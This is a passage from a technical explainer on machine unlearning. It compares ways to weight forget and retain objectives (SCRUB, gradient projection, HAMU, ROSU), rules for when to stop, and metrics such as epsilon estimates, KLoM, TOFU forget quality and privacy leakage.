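UNDO's bigger saving is in labelling. To retrain without Korean, a developer has to find all the Korean text in the pretraining data. UNDO needs labels for only about 0.01 percent of the data, which is enough to run unlearning on the teacher. The rest can stay unlabelled, because the teacher's predictions on Korean text are nearly uniform, so the copy learns little from them.

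The student also inherits the teacher's faults. In the arithmetic task, the team tried full distillation into a randomly initialized model with different teachers. A teacher unlearned with RMU kept only 62 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction and still solved 6.8 percent of the problems it was meant to forget. The uniform-target teacher kept 80 percent accuracy and solved 1.3 percent of those problems, and its student resisted relearning better than the RMU teacher's student did.

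The results were weaker on a real pretrained model. The team applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, Google's 2-billion-parameter model, to remove the hazardous knowledge that WMDP tests. They could afford to distil on 300 million tokens, 0.015 percent of the two trillion that Google had used for pretraining. This was too little to repair much damage:

| α | MMLU accuracy after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.55 |
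| 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 |

At α = 0.6, the setting that worked well in the small experiments, the repaired model did no better than guessing. The team settled for 0.25, which slowed relearning but balanced lasting forgetting and general ability only about as well as other methods. They attribute these results to the short distillation, which is plausible but untested. If the 35 percent from the language task also applied to Gemma, repairing it at α = 0.6 would take about 700 billion tokens. That is a lot of training for unlearning alone, but a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one would do most of it anyway, and would only have to unlearn the teacher first.

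## Weighting and ordering the terms

After choosing a forgetting term and one or more preserving terms, a developer has to decide how much weight to give each, whether to apply them together or in turn, and when to stop.

### Fixed weights

The simplest way to join the terms is a weighted sum whose weights stay the same throughout training. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, tested gradient ascent with a retain-set loss in this form, under the name NegGrad+:

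loss = α × average retain-set loss − (1 − α) × average forget-set loss

α, which the paper calls β, is the weight on the preserving term. To forget 25 of 500 small images, the paper uses α = 0.95, which weights the two losses 19 to 1 in favor of preserving. On datasets with thousands of images it uses 0.9999, or 9,999 to 1, and it warns that small values of α quickly make training explode.

Triantafillou and colleagues later tuned the same method on the face images from the NeurIPS competition, trying α = 0.999, 0.9999 and 0.99999. The largest value worked best, so an even larger one might have done better. At α = 0.99999, the average retain-set loss has 99,999 times the weight of the average forget-set loss. The retain set was about 49 times as large as the forget set, so each retain example counted roughly 2,000 times as much as each forget example. On a second dataset, of handwritten characters,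 the best value was 0.9999.

Such a lopsided weight makes sense because training settles only where the two gradients cancel:

α × retain gradient = (1 − α) × forget gradient

If the forget gradient has a length of 1, the retain gradient must have a length of (1 − α)/α. That is 1 at α = 0.5 but only about 0.00001 at α = 0.99999, which means the model loses almost no performance on the retain set. The tuned method was very close to plain fine-tuning. It made one pass over the data at a learning rate of 0.001, as did the competition's fine-tuning baseline. Its forgetting score was higher than the baseline's, so even this small amount of ascent seems to have helped.

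The values for image classifiers may not suit language models, but they cast some doubt on comparisons that use a fixed weight. The gradient difference baseline on TOFU, for example, corresponds to α = 0.5.

Finding a good weight can take a lot of computation. The organisers tried three values for each of three settings and scored each of the 27 combinations ten times with 512 unlearned models, for a total of 138,240 unlearning runs. The score also requires retrained models, which a developer who needs unlearning doesn't have. The organisers tuned this extensively to give older methods a fair chance against entries built for that score, and they acknowledge that such extensive tuning is not always practical.

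### Taking turns: SCRUB

Kurmanji and colleagues' main method, SCRUB, uses KL divergence from the original model for both forgetting and preserving:

loss = a × KL on the retain set + b × retain-set loss − KL on the forget set

Minimising all of this at once made the loss oscillate, because the model has to stay close to the original on some images while moving away from it on others. SCRUB therefore alternates between a pass over the forget set, which raises the divergence there, and a pass over the retain set, which lowers the other two terms. After several rounds, extra passes over the retain set repair the remaining damage. The learning rate also drops tenfold during training, which Kurmanji and colleagues call crucial for controlling the oscillation.

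Oddly, the recipe starts with a forget pass, when the KL term still has zero gradient, so something else has to move the weights first. Weight decay, which SCRUB also uses, shrinks all weights slightly at each step and would probably be enough.

Kurmanji and colleagues removed parts of the recipe to test their effects. With forget passes alone, errors rose on the retain and validation images as well. With too few forget passes, the model started to classify the forget set correctly again. With equal numbers of forget and retain passes and no repair at the end, no point in training gave a good balance. But six of their twelve published settings use equal numbers, which seems to leave no room for extra repair. The competition organisers also settled on one pass of each kind after tuning. So the final repair is probably useful for some problems and unnecessary for others.

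Alternating between objectives still weights them, because the number of updates for each acts as a weight. To forget one class of CIFAR-10, SCRUB made two passes over 4,000 forget images in batches of 512, and three passes over 36,000 retain images in batches of 128. That is 16 updates for forgetting and 846 for preserving. Batch size alone can make a large difference. With the number of passes fixed, *How Hard Can It Be?* reports forget-set accuracy of 0 percent with batches of 128 and 58.8 percent with batches of 2,048.

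SCRUB did better than NegGrad+, which uses fixed weights, when Kurmanji and colleagues tuned both methods in the same way. In one test, the methods had to forget a class of 400 images from CIFAR-100. SCRUB and the retrained reference both misclassified every forget image, with test errors of 38.3 and 36.9 percent respectively. NegGrad+ misclassified only 49.5 percent of the forget images and had a test error of 43.2 percent. SCRUB also uses different losses, so the order of its steps may not explain the whole difference. On the competition's face images, SCRUB kept high accuracy on retain and test data but had a low forgetting score.

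*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) modifies the original method. It restricts the forget steps to the first 200 of 1,000 and lowers the learning rate because the original value was unstable. It also tries eight values of the KL weight for every result and keeps the best.

### When the gradients conflict

Fixed weights and alternation both leave the two terms free to undo each other's work. Suppose a model has only two weights. The gradient of the forgetting term is (6, 3) and the gradient of the retain-set loss is (−1, 1). Training lowers both terms by stepping against their gradients. A small step of size η against a direction d changes a term by approximately

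change = −η × (gradient of the term · d)

where the dot multiplies matching components and adds the results. A step against the forgetting gradient alone changes the retain loss by −η × (−6 + 3) = +3η, so it makes the retain loss worse. This is *gradient conflict*, and it occurs whenever the dot product of the two gradients is negative.

Adding the gradients gives (5, 4). A step against this sum still raises the retain loss by η, since −5 + 4 = −1. There are two obvious remedies. *Projection* removes the part of the forgetting gradient that conflicts with the retain gradient:

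(6, 3) − (−3/2) × (−1, 1) = (4.5, 4.5)

Here −3 is the dot product of the two gradients and 2 is the squared length of the retain gradient. The result is at right angles to the retain gradient, so a step along it leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order. The other remedy is to give the retain gradient more weight. With a weight of 4, the sum is (2, 7), and a step in the opposite direction lowers both terms.

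Projection is itself a choice of weight, because (4.5, 4.5) is the forgetting gradient plus 1.5 times the retain gradient. For a general weight λ on the retain gradient, the forgetting term changes by −(45 − 3λ)η and the retain loss by −(2λ − 3)η. Any weight between 1.5 and 15 therefore lowers both. Several published rules amount to different choices of λ:

| Rule | λ | Forgetting term | Retain loss |
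|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | −42η | +η |
| Project the forgetting gradient | 1.5 | −40.5η | 0 |
| Project each gradient, then average (PCGrad) | 2.3 | −38η | −1.7η |
| Hand-picked weight | 4 | −33η | −5η |
| Scale both gradients to length 1, then add | 4.7 | −30.8η | −6.5η |

(To make the rows comparable, the table scales every direction so that the forgetting gradient has a weight of 1.)

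Scaling both gradients to the same length before adding them stops a growing forgetting gradient from dominating the update. With only two terms, it also gives the same direction as the Nash bargaining solution. *MUNBa* (2024) uses this solution, treating the two terms as players in a bargaining game and maximising the product of their gains. For a step of fixed length, each term's gain is proportional to the cosine of the angle between its gradient and the step. The product of the two cosines is largest when the step points halfway between the gradients, which is also the direction of the sum of the scaled gradients.

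### Projection with a tolerance

Methods built for training on several tasks at once, such as PCGrad, are designed to take steps that help every objective, or at least harm none. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery* that this approach suits unlearning poorly. The original model already has about the lowest retain loss it can reach, so few steps improve both terms, and such methods may stop before the model has forgotten much. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, projection removes the entire forgetting gradient and training stops.

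EUPMU allows the retain loss to rise by a tolerance ε per unit of learning rate. In the two-weight example, this makes λ = (3 − ε)/2. Setting ε = 0 gives ordinary projection, and setting ε = 1 gives the plain sum.

Projection normally needs a separate gradient for each term, which doubles the cost of computing gradients. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by adjusting λ according to what the last step did to the retain loss:

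new λ = old λ − β × [(retain loss before − retain loss after)/η + ε]

If η = 0.01, β = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and the retain loss rises by 0.02, the bracket is −2 + 0.5 = −1.5. This raises λ by 0.15, so the next step protects the retain set more. Each update takes one backward pass instead of two, plus a forward pass to measure the new retain loss. A faster variant skips the forward pass by comparing the losses of successive batches, but it can be less stable because batches differ.

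### Setting the amount of forgetting

The 2026 method HAMU, from *How Hard Can It Be?*, turns the constraint around. The developer chooses how much each step must raise the forget loss, Q, and the algorithm finds the step of length at most R that does this at the lowest cost to the retain set. Sometimes an ordinary step on the retain loss already forgets enough, and HAMU simply takes it. Otherwise it mixes the two gradients. If the gradients conflict and θ is the angle between them, no step can deliver the required forgetting without raising the retain loss when

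Q > R × length of the forget gradient × sin θ

In the two-weight example, the forget gradient has length 6.71 and sin θ is 0.95, so the limit is 6.36R. A step of the same length that ignored the retain set could achieve 6.71R. Protecting the retain set therefore reduces forgetting by only about 5 percent here, but the reduction approaches 100 percent as the gradients become directly opposed.

The dot product of the two loss gradients also measures how hard the task is. On CIFAR-10, it closely tracked the similarity between the forget and retain sets. HAMU beat the other methods most clearly when the sets were similar. When the forget set was a random sample of all classes, no method could raise the forget loss without raising the retain loss.

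A variant, HAMU-U, fixes the improvement on the retain set and forgets as much as possible. The paper compared both with other methods on 10 percent of a watermarked version of TOFU, using Llama 2 7B:

| Method | Utility | Token accuracy on the forget set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.779 | 90.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.966 | 94.1 |
| Gradient difference | 0.188 | 48.5 |
| PCGrad | 0.189 | 48.5 |
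| GRU (projects the forget gradient only) | 0.000 | 0.2 |
| SCRUB | 0.575 | 56.2 |
| HAMU | 0.907 | 75.4 |
| HAMU-U | 0.788 | 66.3 |

PCGrad made almost no difference compared with the plain sum, probably because the gradients barely conflicted. In related runs on the same data, their dot product averaged about 0.0004 with each gradient clipped to a length of at most 1. If most gradients reached that length, they were almost at right angles, and projection had almost nothing to remove. GRU collapsed just as plain ascent did. As the paper describes it, GRU's update has no step that lowers the retain loss, so nothing corrects errors from curvature and small batches.

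HAMU's higher utility comes partly from extra training on the retain set, which raised utility even further when used alone. HAMU also forgot much less than gradient difference. When the forget and retain gradients are at right angles and have length 1, HAMU's update with the paper's default Q is 0.5 times the forget gradient (uphill) plus 0.87 times the retain gradient (downhill). A developer could set that ratio by hand after normalising the gradients. The comparison doesn't include such a baseline, and SCRUB ran with the weights from its public code, so some of HAMU's advantage may come from scaling the gradients well.

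### Moving the point where the retain gradient is taken

*Bi-level* methods put one objective inside the other. BLADE, for example, repairs performance on the retain set before each forgetting step. Unlearning-Aware Minimization (UAM), another bi-level method, first shifts the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest, then computes the retain gradient at the shifted point and applies it to the unshifted weights. This trains the model to do well on the retain set once it has begun to forget.

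If the gradients conflict, however, the shift also raises the retain loss, and the retain step has to undo that increase first. ROSU, the method in *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (Cai, Choi and colleagues, 2026), projects the shift so that it leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order. It then forgets by taking a larger step in the same projected direction. In the two-weight example, this is the direction of (4.5, 4.5).

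They tested it on forgetting a random 10 percent of the training images. The accuracy gap in the table adds up the differences from the retrained reference in accuracy on the retain, forget and test sets:

| Method | Gap, CIFAR-10 | Gap, CIFAR-100 | Minutes, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 5.75 | 23.98 | 1.6 |
| PCGrad | 4.08 | 11.80 | 2.0 |
| OrthoGrad (projects the final update) | 2.05 | 8.93 | 7.6 |
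| UAM | 2.43 | 2.54 | 2.4 |
| ROSU | 0.26 | 0.67 | 2.9 |
| Retraining | 0 | 0 | 33.8 |

ROSU matched the retrained model's accuracy very closely, but an unlearned model should also match it on other measures, such as membership inference. On CIFAR-10, a membership inference test classed 11.6 percent of the forget set as unseen for the retrained model, 8.9 percent for PCGrad and 7.9 percent for ROSU, so PCGrad was slightly closer on that measure.

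The theory also doesn't fully explain the result. ROSU replaces the curvature of the forget loss with a fixed, very rough approximation. When Cai and colleagues used the true curvature instead, training diverged in the two random-forgetting settings where the gradients conflicted most.

On TOFU with Llama 3.2 1B, they report strong conflict between the gradients, unlike the near-right angles that *How Hard Can It Be?* seems to have found with a larger model. ROSU had the best overall score, at 0.58, followed by RMU with 0.54 and UAM with 0.50. PCGrad scored 0.06 and gradient difference 0.00. The overall score is a harmonic mean of removal, privacy and utility, so a zero in any one makes it zero. Gradient difference scored 0.99 on removal and 0.77 on utility, but 0.00 on privacy. That looks like too much forgetting, which a smaller weight on the forgetting term might have fixed. The selection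 procedure used only removal and utility, so the privacy score didn't count against the larger weight.

### Whether adaptive rules beat tuned weights

The published evidence does not show whether these methods beat well-tuned fixed weights. At any single step, projection, normalisation and HAMU all produce a weighted sum of the two gradients, so a suitable weight would give the same direction. These methods can change the weight as the gradients change, and their settings may be easier to choose. There is some evidence for the second advantage with HAMU, because the forgetting it achieved on CIFAR-10 was almost exactly proportional to the Q the user requested.

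Cai and colleagues' image comparison includes fine-tuning and ascent separately but no weighted sum of the two. The HAMU experiments include the sum but use the same learning rate for every method. Kurmanji and colleagues tuned their fixed weights carefully, and SCRUB still outperformed the fixed-weight baselines, but it used different losses. A fairer test would normalise both gradients, search over their ratio on a logarithmic scale, and give each adaptive method the same number of trials. Adaptive methods also have settings to tune, such as the learning rate, shift size, and level and schedule of the forgetting step that Cai and colleagues select for ROSU.

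A well-implemented step takes a moderate amount of extra time and memory. In the HAMU paper's image experiments, one pass took 0.87 seconds with gradient difference, 0.98 with HAMU and 1.06 with SCRUB. Peak GPU memory was 7.65 gigabytes for both gradient difference and HAMU, and 8.87 for SCRUB, which keeps a copy of the original model. HAMU's low memory figure depends on using two GPUs, one holding the forget gradient and the other the retain gradient. A simple implementation on a single GPU would have to store both. Projection methods can also be slow. OrthoGrad took 7.6 minutes in the CIFAR-10 comparison, though this was still less than a quarter of the time needed for retraining.

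### When to stop

Even with good weights, a developer must still decide how long to train. SCRUB's basic rule is to stop once the error on the forget set has risen without harming performance on the retain set. This suits a developer who wants the highest possible error, for instance to remove wrong labels. For privacy, the error should be only as high as the retrained reference model's, and the developer doesn't know that level without retraining.

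Kurmanji and colleagues estimate it with a procedure they call *rewinding*. They save the model after every pass and set aside validation images of the same kind as the forget set. If the forget set contains only cats, the validation images are all cats. At the end of training, they measure the model's error on these images, which it never trained on. They then return to the saved model whose error on the forget set is closest to that validation error.

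In one CIFAR-10 test, the forget set was 100 images from a single class. A membership inference attack distinguished forgotten from unseen images with 78.0 percent accuracy on SCRUB's final model, 58.7 percent after rewinding, and 54.0 percent on the retrained reference. Guessing would give 50 percent. Rewinding is less reliable for very small forget sets. With ten images from one CIFAR-100 class, the retrained model misclassified 19 percent of them, SCRUB 45 percent, and the rewound model 40 percent. Rewinding also cannot help when SCRUB's final model has forgotten too little, because there is no later model to move to.

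HAMU's limit on Q provides another stopping rule. Conflict tends to grow during unlearning, and the algorithm stops when it can no longer forget as much as required without raising the retain loss. On CIFAR-10 this happened slightly after performance on the retain set had begun to fall, so the paper suggests stopping a little before the limit. The rule detects when further forgetting would raise the retain loss, but the model may reach the retrained reference's level long before that point, or may still not have reached it.

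Even a perfect estimate of the average error would not be enough, because each forget example has its own correct level. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev et al., 2024) calls this the *missing targets* problem. Suppose the original model gives the right label a probability of 0.99 on two photographs, and a retrained model would give 0.9 on a typical face and 0.3 on an unusual one. If unlearning lowers both probabilities at the same speed, the typical face reaches its target first. When both are at 0.6, the average is right, but the model has forgotten the typical face too much and the unusual one too little. A membership inference attack on individual examples could detect both errors.

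Georgiev and colleagues predict what a retrained model would output for each example and train the model to match the prediction. The predictions come from data attribution, which estimates how individual training examples affect a model's outputs and can take a lot of computation. Training on an example effectively stops once the output matches its target, so the examples no longer have to share one stopping time. Reverse-KL distillation has the same advantage, since its teacher supplies a target for every token. In both cases, the result can only be as good as the estimated targets. A developer removing hazardous knowledge has an easier task, because the score expected from guessing is known in advance.

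## Measuring how much was forgotten

A developer needs a way to measure forgetting to know when to stop unlearning. For a deletion request, the usual standard is that nobody examining the unlearned model can distinguish it from the retrained reference. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) frames this as a game in which an attacker receives a model and guesses whether the developer retrained it without a person's data or used an approximate method to unlearn that data. A higher rate of correct guesses indicates worse unlearning.

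### When the retrained reference is the wrong standard

To check whether hazardous knowledge was removed, developers compare the model's accuracy on dangerous topics with random guessing rather than with a retrained model. On 1,000 four-choice questions, guessing scores within about 2.7 points of 25 percent 95 percent of the time. Zephyr scored 31.2 percent on WMDP's biosecurity questions after unlearning with RMU, which is therefore close to guessing but probably still above it. A score far below 25 percent would also be a bad sign, because a model has to recognise the right answer to avoid it so reliably.

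Triantafillou and colleagues mention another exception, the removal of mislabelled or manipulated training data. If wrong labels caused a model to confuse two classes, the developer wants to remove that confusion and may not care whether the model matches a retrained one in other ways.

### Estimating ε from an attacker's mistakes

The (ε, δ) definition behind certified unlearning also gives a way to measure forgetting by experiment. Apart from a small allowance δ, it requires that no set of models be more than e^ε times as likely under unlearning as under retraining, or the reverse. An attacker's decision rule picks out such a set, namely the models that it labels "retrained". Let the false positive rate (FPR) be the share of unlearned models that the rule wrongly labels "retrained", and the false negative rate (FNR) the share of retrained models that it wrongly labels "unlearned". The definition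 then requires

1 − FNR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × FNR + δ

Solving both for ε and taking the larger result gives the estimate:

ε = max{ ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR), ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR) }

Suppose an attacker has a false positive rate of 0.2 and a false negative rate of 0.3, and δ is close to zero. Then

ln(0.8/0.3) ≈ 0.98

ln(0.7/0.2) ≈ 1.25

The estimate of ε is about 1.25. The attacker labels 70 percent of the retrained models "retrained" but only 20 percent of the unlearned ones, a ratio of 3.5, and ln 3.5 is about 1.25. An attacker who tosses a coin has both error rates at 0.5, which gives an ε of zero.

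A weak attack also produces a low ε, even when the unlearning is bad. Sampling error aside, the estimate is a lower bound on the true value, so evaluators try many attacks and keep the strongest. If they choose the strongest attack using the same models they then score, the estimate is biased slightly upward, and even two batches of retrained models will look slightly different.

### The competition's forgetting score

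The organisers of the 2023 NeurIPS competition estimated ε separately for each image in the forget set. They ran the image through 512 unlearned and 512 retrained models and recorded the probability p that each model assigned to the correct age group. They then rescaled p to ln(p/(1 − p)) to make its distribution more bell-shaped. For each image, an attacker had to tell the 512 values from the unlearned models apart from the 512 from the retrained models.

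Some attacks used a single threshold and assigned everything above it to one kind of model. Others used a pair of thresholds and assigned everything between them to whichever kind had the more tightly clustered numbers. The two-threshold attacks detect a method whose outputs have the right average but vary too little from run to run. The organisers kept the largest ε for each image. They set ε to infinity if a rule separated the two sets perfectly, and discarded rules for which exactly one error rate was zero because they attributed such results to the small number of models.

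They then sorted the ε values into bins 0.5 wide and gave an image in bin n

points = 2/2ⁿ

| ε for the image | Bin | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 4 | 0.125 |

An image with an ε of 1.25 scores 0.25 points. A reader of the 2024 competition report could easily calculate 0.5 instead, because its text numbers the bins from 1 but its formula, which divides ε by 0.5 and rounds down, numbers them from 0. The organisers' scoring document, *Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (2023), numbers them from 1 and lists the same points as the table. Numbering from 0 would double every score without changing the ranking. The smallest non-zero error rate among 512 models is 1/512, so the largest finite ε is ln 511, or about 6.2. The document therefore uses 13 bins, up to an ε of 6.5.

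The forgetting score is the average number of points over the forget set. The organisers considered using the worst image's score instead, but many methods look alike in the worst case. An average can hide the fact that unlearning achieved nothing for some people in the forget set. If half the images are indistinguishable and the attacker separates the other half perfectly, the score is 0.5, the same as if every image had an ε between 0.5 and 1.

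The larger problem, which the organisers acknowledge, is the amount of computation required. In their most careful analysis, Triantafillou and colleagues trained 1,024 original and 1,024 retrained models afresh for each of 20 repetitions, or 20,480 retrainings in total. Reusing one set of 1,024 gave similar scores and the same ranking, but this still takes 1,024 retrainings, and the purpose of unlearning is to avoid retraining even once. A developer could test a method once and then rely on it for later requests, but only with good reason to think that it works equally well on other forget sets. The competition's definition covers a single dataset and a single forget set.

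### Accuracy gaps and membership inference

The cheapest common measure is the *accuracy gap*, the absolute difference between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the forget set. For the competition's fine-tuning baseline, the gap was 8 percentage points. (The competition report calls this the "lowest" gap, but in the same sentence counts it as a poor result.)

Triantafillou and colleagues found several methods with similar gaps and very different forgetting scores. An average can hide such differences. Suppose every retrained model classifies photograph A correctly and photograph B wrongly, while every unlearned model does the reverse. Both kinds of model get half the photographs right, so the gap is zero, but either photograph is enough to tell them apart. Accuracy also ignores confidence, so a model that gives the right label a probability of 0.99 scores the same as one that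 gives it 0.55.

Membership inference uses the model's confidence. In a simple version, the evaluator trains one classifier to distinguish the model's outputs on forget examples from its outputs on unseen examples. Unlearning passes if this classifier does no better than it would on a retrained model. Using one classifier for all examples makes the test weak, because an unusual photograph that the model has only partly forgotten can have the same loss as an ordinary photograph that was never in its training data.

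Stronger attacks build a separate rule for each example. They train many models, some that unlearned the example and some that were never trained on it, and fit a bell curve to each group's outputs. According to Triantafillou and colleagues, *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* showed that earlier papers had overstated how much privacy unlearning provided because they used weaker attacks.

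A useless model can pass a test that uses even a strong membership attack. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an unlearning method that turns the model into a random classifier. An attack that only compares forgotten examples with unseen ones finds no difference, because the model classifies both at random.

### KL divergence of margins

Georgiev and colleagues therefore compare the unlearned models directly with models that never saw the forget set. Their measure, *KL divergence of margins* (KLoM), uses the classifier's margin, which reflects how strongly the model favours the correct class over the others. For an example x,

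KLoM(x) = KL(margins of reference models on x ‖ margins of unlearned models on x)

They collect margins from 100 models of each kind and sort them into 20 bins. To take a case with only two bins, suppose the reference models fall equally into both and the unlearned models split 90 to 10. Then

KLoM = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

A KLoM score of zero means a perfect match, and scores are capped at about 12 for distributions that do not overlap. A random classifier scores badly because its margins differ from the reference's. Georgiev and colleagues also compute KLoM on retain and validation examples, and report the 95th percentile in each group because a good average can mask a few badly handled examples.

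The reference models can be any useful models that have never seen the forget set, even if they come from a different training procedure. This might help a developer who already has such models. Otherwise KLoM still needs many retrainings. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) reduces the computation by using 10 models and 10 bins per comparison, for a total of 10 original, 30 retrained and 120 unlearned models. With only 10 models per comparison, moving one model to another bin shifts 10 percent of the distribution, so small differences in the score mean little.

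### TOFU's truth ratio and forget quality

Nobody can afford to retrain a large language model hundreds of times. Maini and colleagues instead train one reference model and use the questions in the forget set as their sample. For each question they calculate

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of a reworded right answer

Each probability is a geometric mean over the answer's tokens, so long answers are not at a disadvantage. One question is what genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The reworded right answer ends in "Historical Fiction", and a wrong one has the same wording but ends in "Romance". Maini and colleagues reword the right answer because fine-tuning raises the probability of the exact training sentence, which would exaggerate the model's knowledge.

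If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.15 on average, the truth ratio is 0.15 / 0.6 = 0.25. As the model stops preferring the right answer, the ratio rises towards 1. Papers define the ratio differently. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared software framework for testing unlearning, divides the probability of the right answer by the sum of that probability and the average probability of the wrong answers. The same model then scores 0.8, and a higher score means that the model has retained more knowledge.

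Even a model never trained on text about the author rates some wrong answers as less plausible than the right one, so the target is not a ratio of exactly 1 on every question. Maini and colleagues therefore use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the unlearned model's whole set of ratios with the reference model's. The test statistic D is the largest difference, over all values x, between the shares of the two models' ratios that are at or below x.

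*Forget quality* is the p-value of this test, the probability that two samples from the same distribution would differ by at least D. A low p-value is evidence that the models differ. With n questions for each model, small p-values are approximately

p ≈ 2 × exp(−n × D²)

The number of questions therefore matters as much as the difference between the models. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, list the sizes of TOFU's three forget sets as 40, 200 and 400 questions. For the same D of 0.1, they give very different results (the first p-value comes from the full formula, since the approximation fails for large ones):

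| Questions | p-value when D = 0.1 | Largest D that passes at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

A model can easily pass on the smallest forget set and fail on the largest even when the mismatch is the same. Forget quality is therefore not comparable between forget sets of different sizes, and papers would be easier to compare if they also reported D.

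A high p-value shows only that the test found no difference. With 40 questions, a forget quality of 0.92 is compatible with a D of about one eighth. Gupta and colleagues measured forget quality above 0.91 in models that still revealed most of the facts when given adversarial prompts.

A difference between two high p-values is even weaker evidence of better forgetting. When Maini and colleagues compared models that had not been trained on the forget questions used in the comparison, the p-values ranged from 0.77 to 0.99. These p-values are probably high because both models answer the same questions, whereas the test assumes independent samples. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the gap between 0.79 for NPO and 0.99 for SimNPO is about as large as that range, so it is poor evidence that SimNPO forgets better.

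Forget quality can also miss a mismatch. It compares the two sets of ratios without matching them by question, so errors on different questions can cancel out. Maini and colleagues concede that a model that produces gibberish can score well, because it may give right and wrong answers similarly low probabilities. They rely on the separate utility score to detect such models.

### Verbatim extraction

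Measures of extraction ask how much of the forget-set text the model can still produce, and most need no reference model. *Exact memorisation* is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly when it sees the true text up to that point. *Extraction strength* depends on how much of the text the model needs before it can finish the rest without an error:

extraction strength = 1 − (tokens needed as a prompt / tokens in the text)

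If the model can complete a 50-token passage from its first 10 tokens, the extraction strength is 0.8. Extraction strength is much stricter about errors than exact memorisation. If the model predicts every token correctly except the 49th, exact memorisation is 0.98, but extraction strength is 0.02 because the prompt has to include the 49th token.

Many papers instead report ROUGE, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the true one. Dorna and colleagues point out that TOFU's long answers inflate the score, since a model can match most of the wording and still get the fact wrong. In the Montenegro example, a full-sentence answer that wrongly said "Romance" would share most of its words with the right answer.

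All three measures suit copyrighted text better than private facts, which a model can reveal by paraphrasing. A score of zero isn't always the right target, because the retrained reference model scored 20.8 for verbatim recall on MUSE's News task. A model that scores far below that may have forgotten too much.

### Privacy leakage

MUSE checks for this with *privacy leakage*, which measures membership inference against the reference. The attack scores each text by how familiar it seems to the model, usually from the average log-probability of its least likely tokens (a method called Min-K). The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a random forget-set text gets a higher familiarity score than a random unseen text. Then

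privacy leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of reference) / AUC of reference

The reference's AUC should be 0.5 if the forget-set and unseen texts are of the same kind, but they rarely match perfectly, and dividing by the reference's value partly corrects for that. Suppose it is 0.5. An unlearned model with an AUC of 0.7 has a leakage of 0.4, because the forget-set texts still look familiar to it. An AUC of 0.2 gives −0.6, because they now look *less* familiar than texts the model has never seen. The best value is zero. (Some papers orient the AUC the other way, which reverses the signs.)

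*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) converts the leakage into a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting its absolute value from 1 and setting negative results to 0. The two models above would score 0.6 and 0.4. This score is easy to average, but it no longer shows whether a model forgot too little or too much.

The privacy leakage metric requires a retrained model and unseen texts that closely resemble the forget set. To add the metric to TOFU, Dorna and colleagues had to generate new fictional authors with the same GPT-4 prompts used for the original ones. A company that deletes a real customer's records may have neither a retrained model nor a good set of comparable records.

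### Forgetting too much

Suppose the original model gives a private answer a probability of 0.99 (a loss of 0.01), and models trained without that answer give it a probability between 0.2 and 0.5 (losses between 0.7 and 1.6). Gradient ascent might lower the probability to 0.0001 (a loss of 9.2). An attacker who labels everything with a loss above 5 as "unlearned" would then identify this answer. Triantafillou and colleagues mention the term "Streisand effect" for cases like this, in which trying to remove an example makes it more noticeable.

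A measure that only rewards low recall will therefore favour methods that expose the forget set. Dorna and colleagues show this on TOFU with a forgetting score that combines four measures of memorisation and a privacy score that combines four membership attacks. Higher forgetting scores mean that less knowledge remains:

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 0.10 |
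| Training on "I don't know" | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Retrained reference | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Ascent + retain-set loss | 0.97 | 0.003 |

Ascent with a retain-set loss has by far the best forgetting score and the worst privacy. SimNPO forgets almost exactly as much as retraining would and has the best privacy of the unlearning methods.

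The low privacy scores of NPO and AltPO probably reflect their settings more than the methods. Dorna and colleagues tuned each method without considering privacy, reasoning that a real developer would have no retrained model to compare with. Lee, Kim and Jo included membership inference in their tuning, and in their runs NPO scored 0.88 and AltPO 0.95 on a similar combination of four attacks. A developer who tunes either method only for low recall is likely to make the model forget too much.

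### Testing the metrics themselves

To learn which metrics to trust, Dorna and colleagues tested 12 of them on Llama 3.2 1B and the largest TOFU forget set. To assess *faithfulness*, they trained 30 models on the forget-set facts in various forms, such as biographies and paraphrased questions, and 30 on similar data without those facts. A metric's faithfulness is the probability that it gives a random model from the first group a higher knowledge score than a random model from the second.

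For *robustness*, they took about 400 unlearned models and kept those that the metric classed as unlearned and that had lost at most 20 percent of their utility. They then either rounded the weights to 4 bits, which should not bring knowledge back, or trained the model briefly on the forget set again. A metric loses points if its knowledge score jumps after rounding, or if the score rises faster during retraining than it does for the reference. If retraining raises the score by 0.6 for the unlearned model and by 0.3 for the reference, the metric gets 0.5. A low value means that the metric classed models as unlearned when they still held much of the knowledge.

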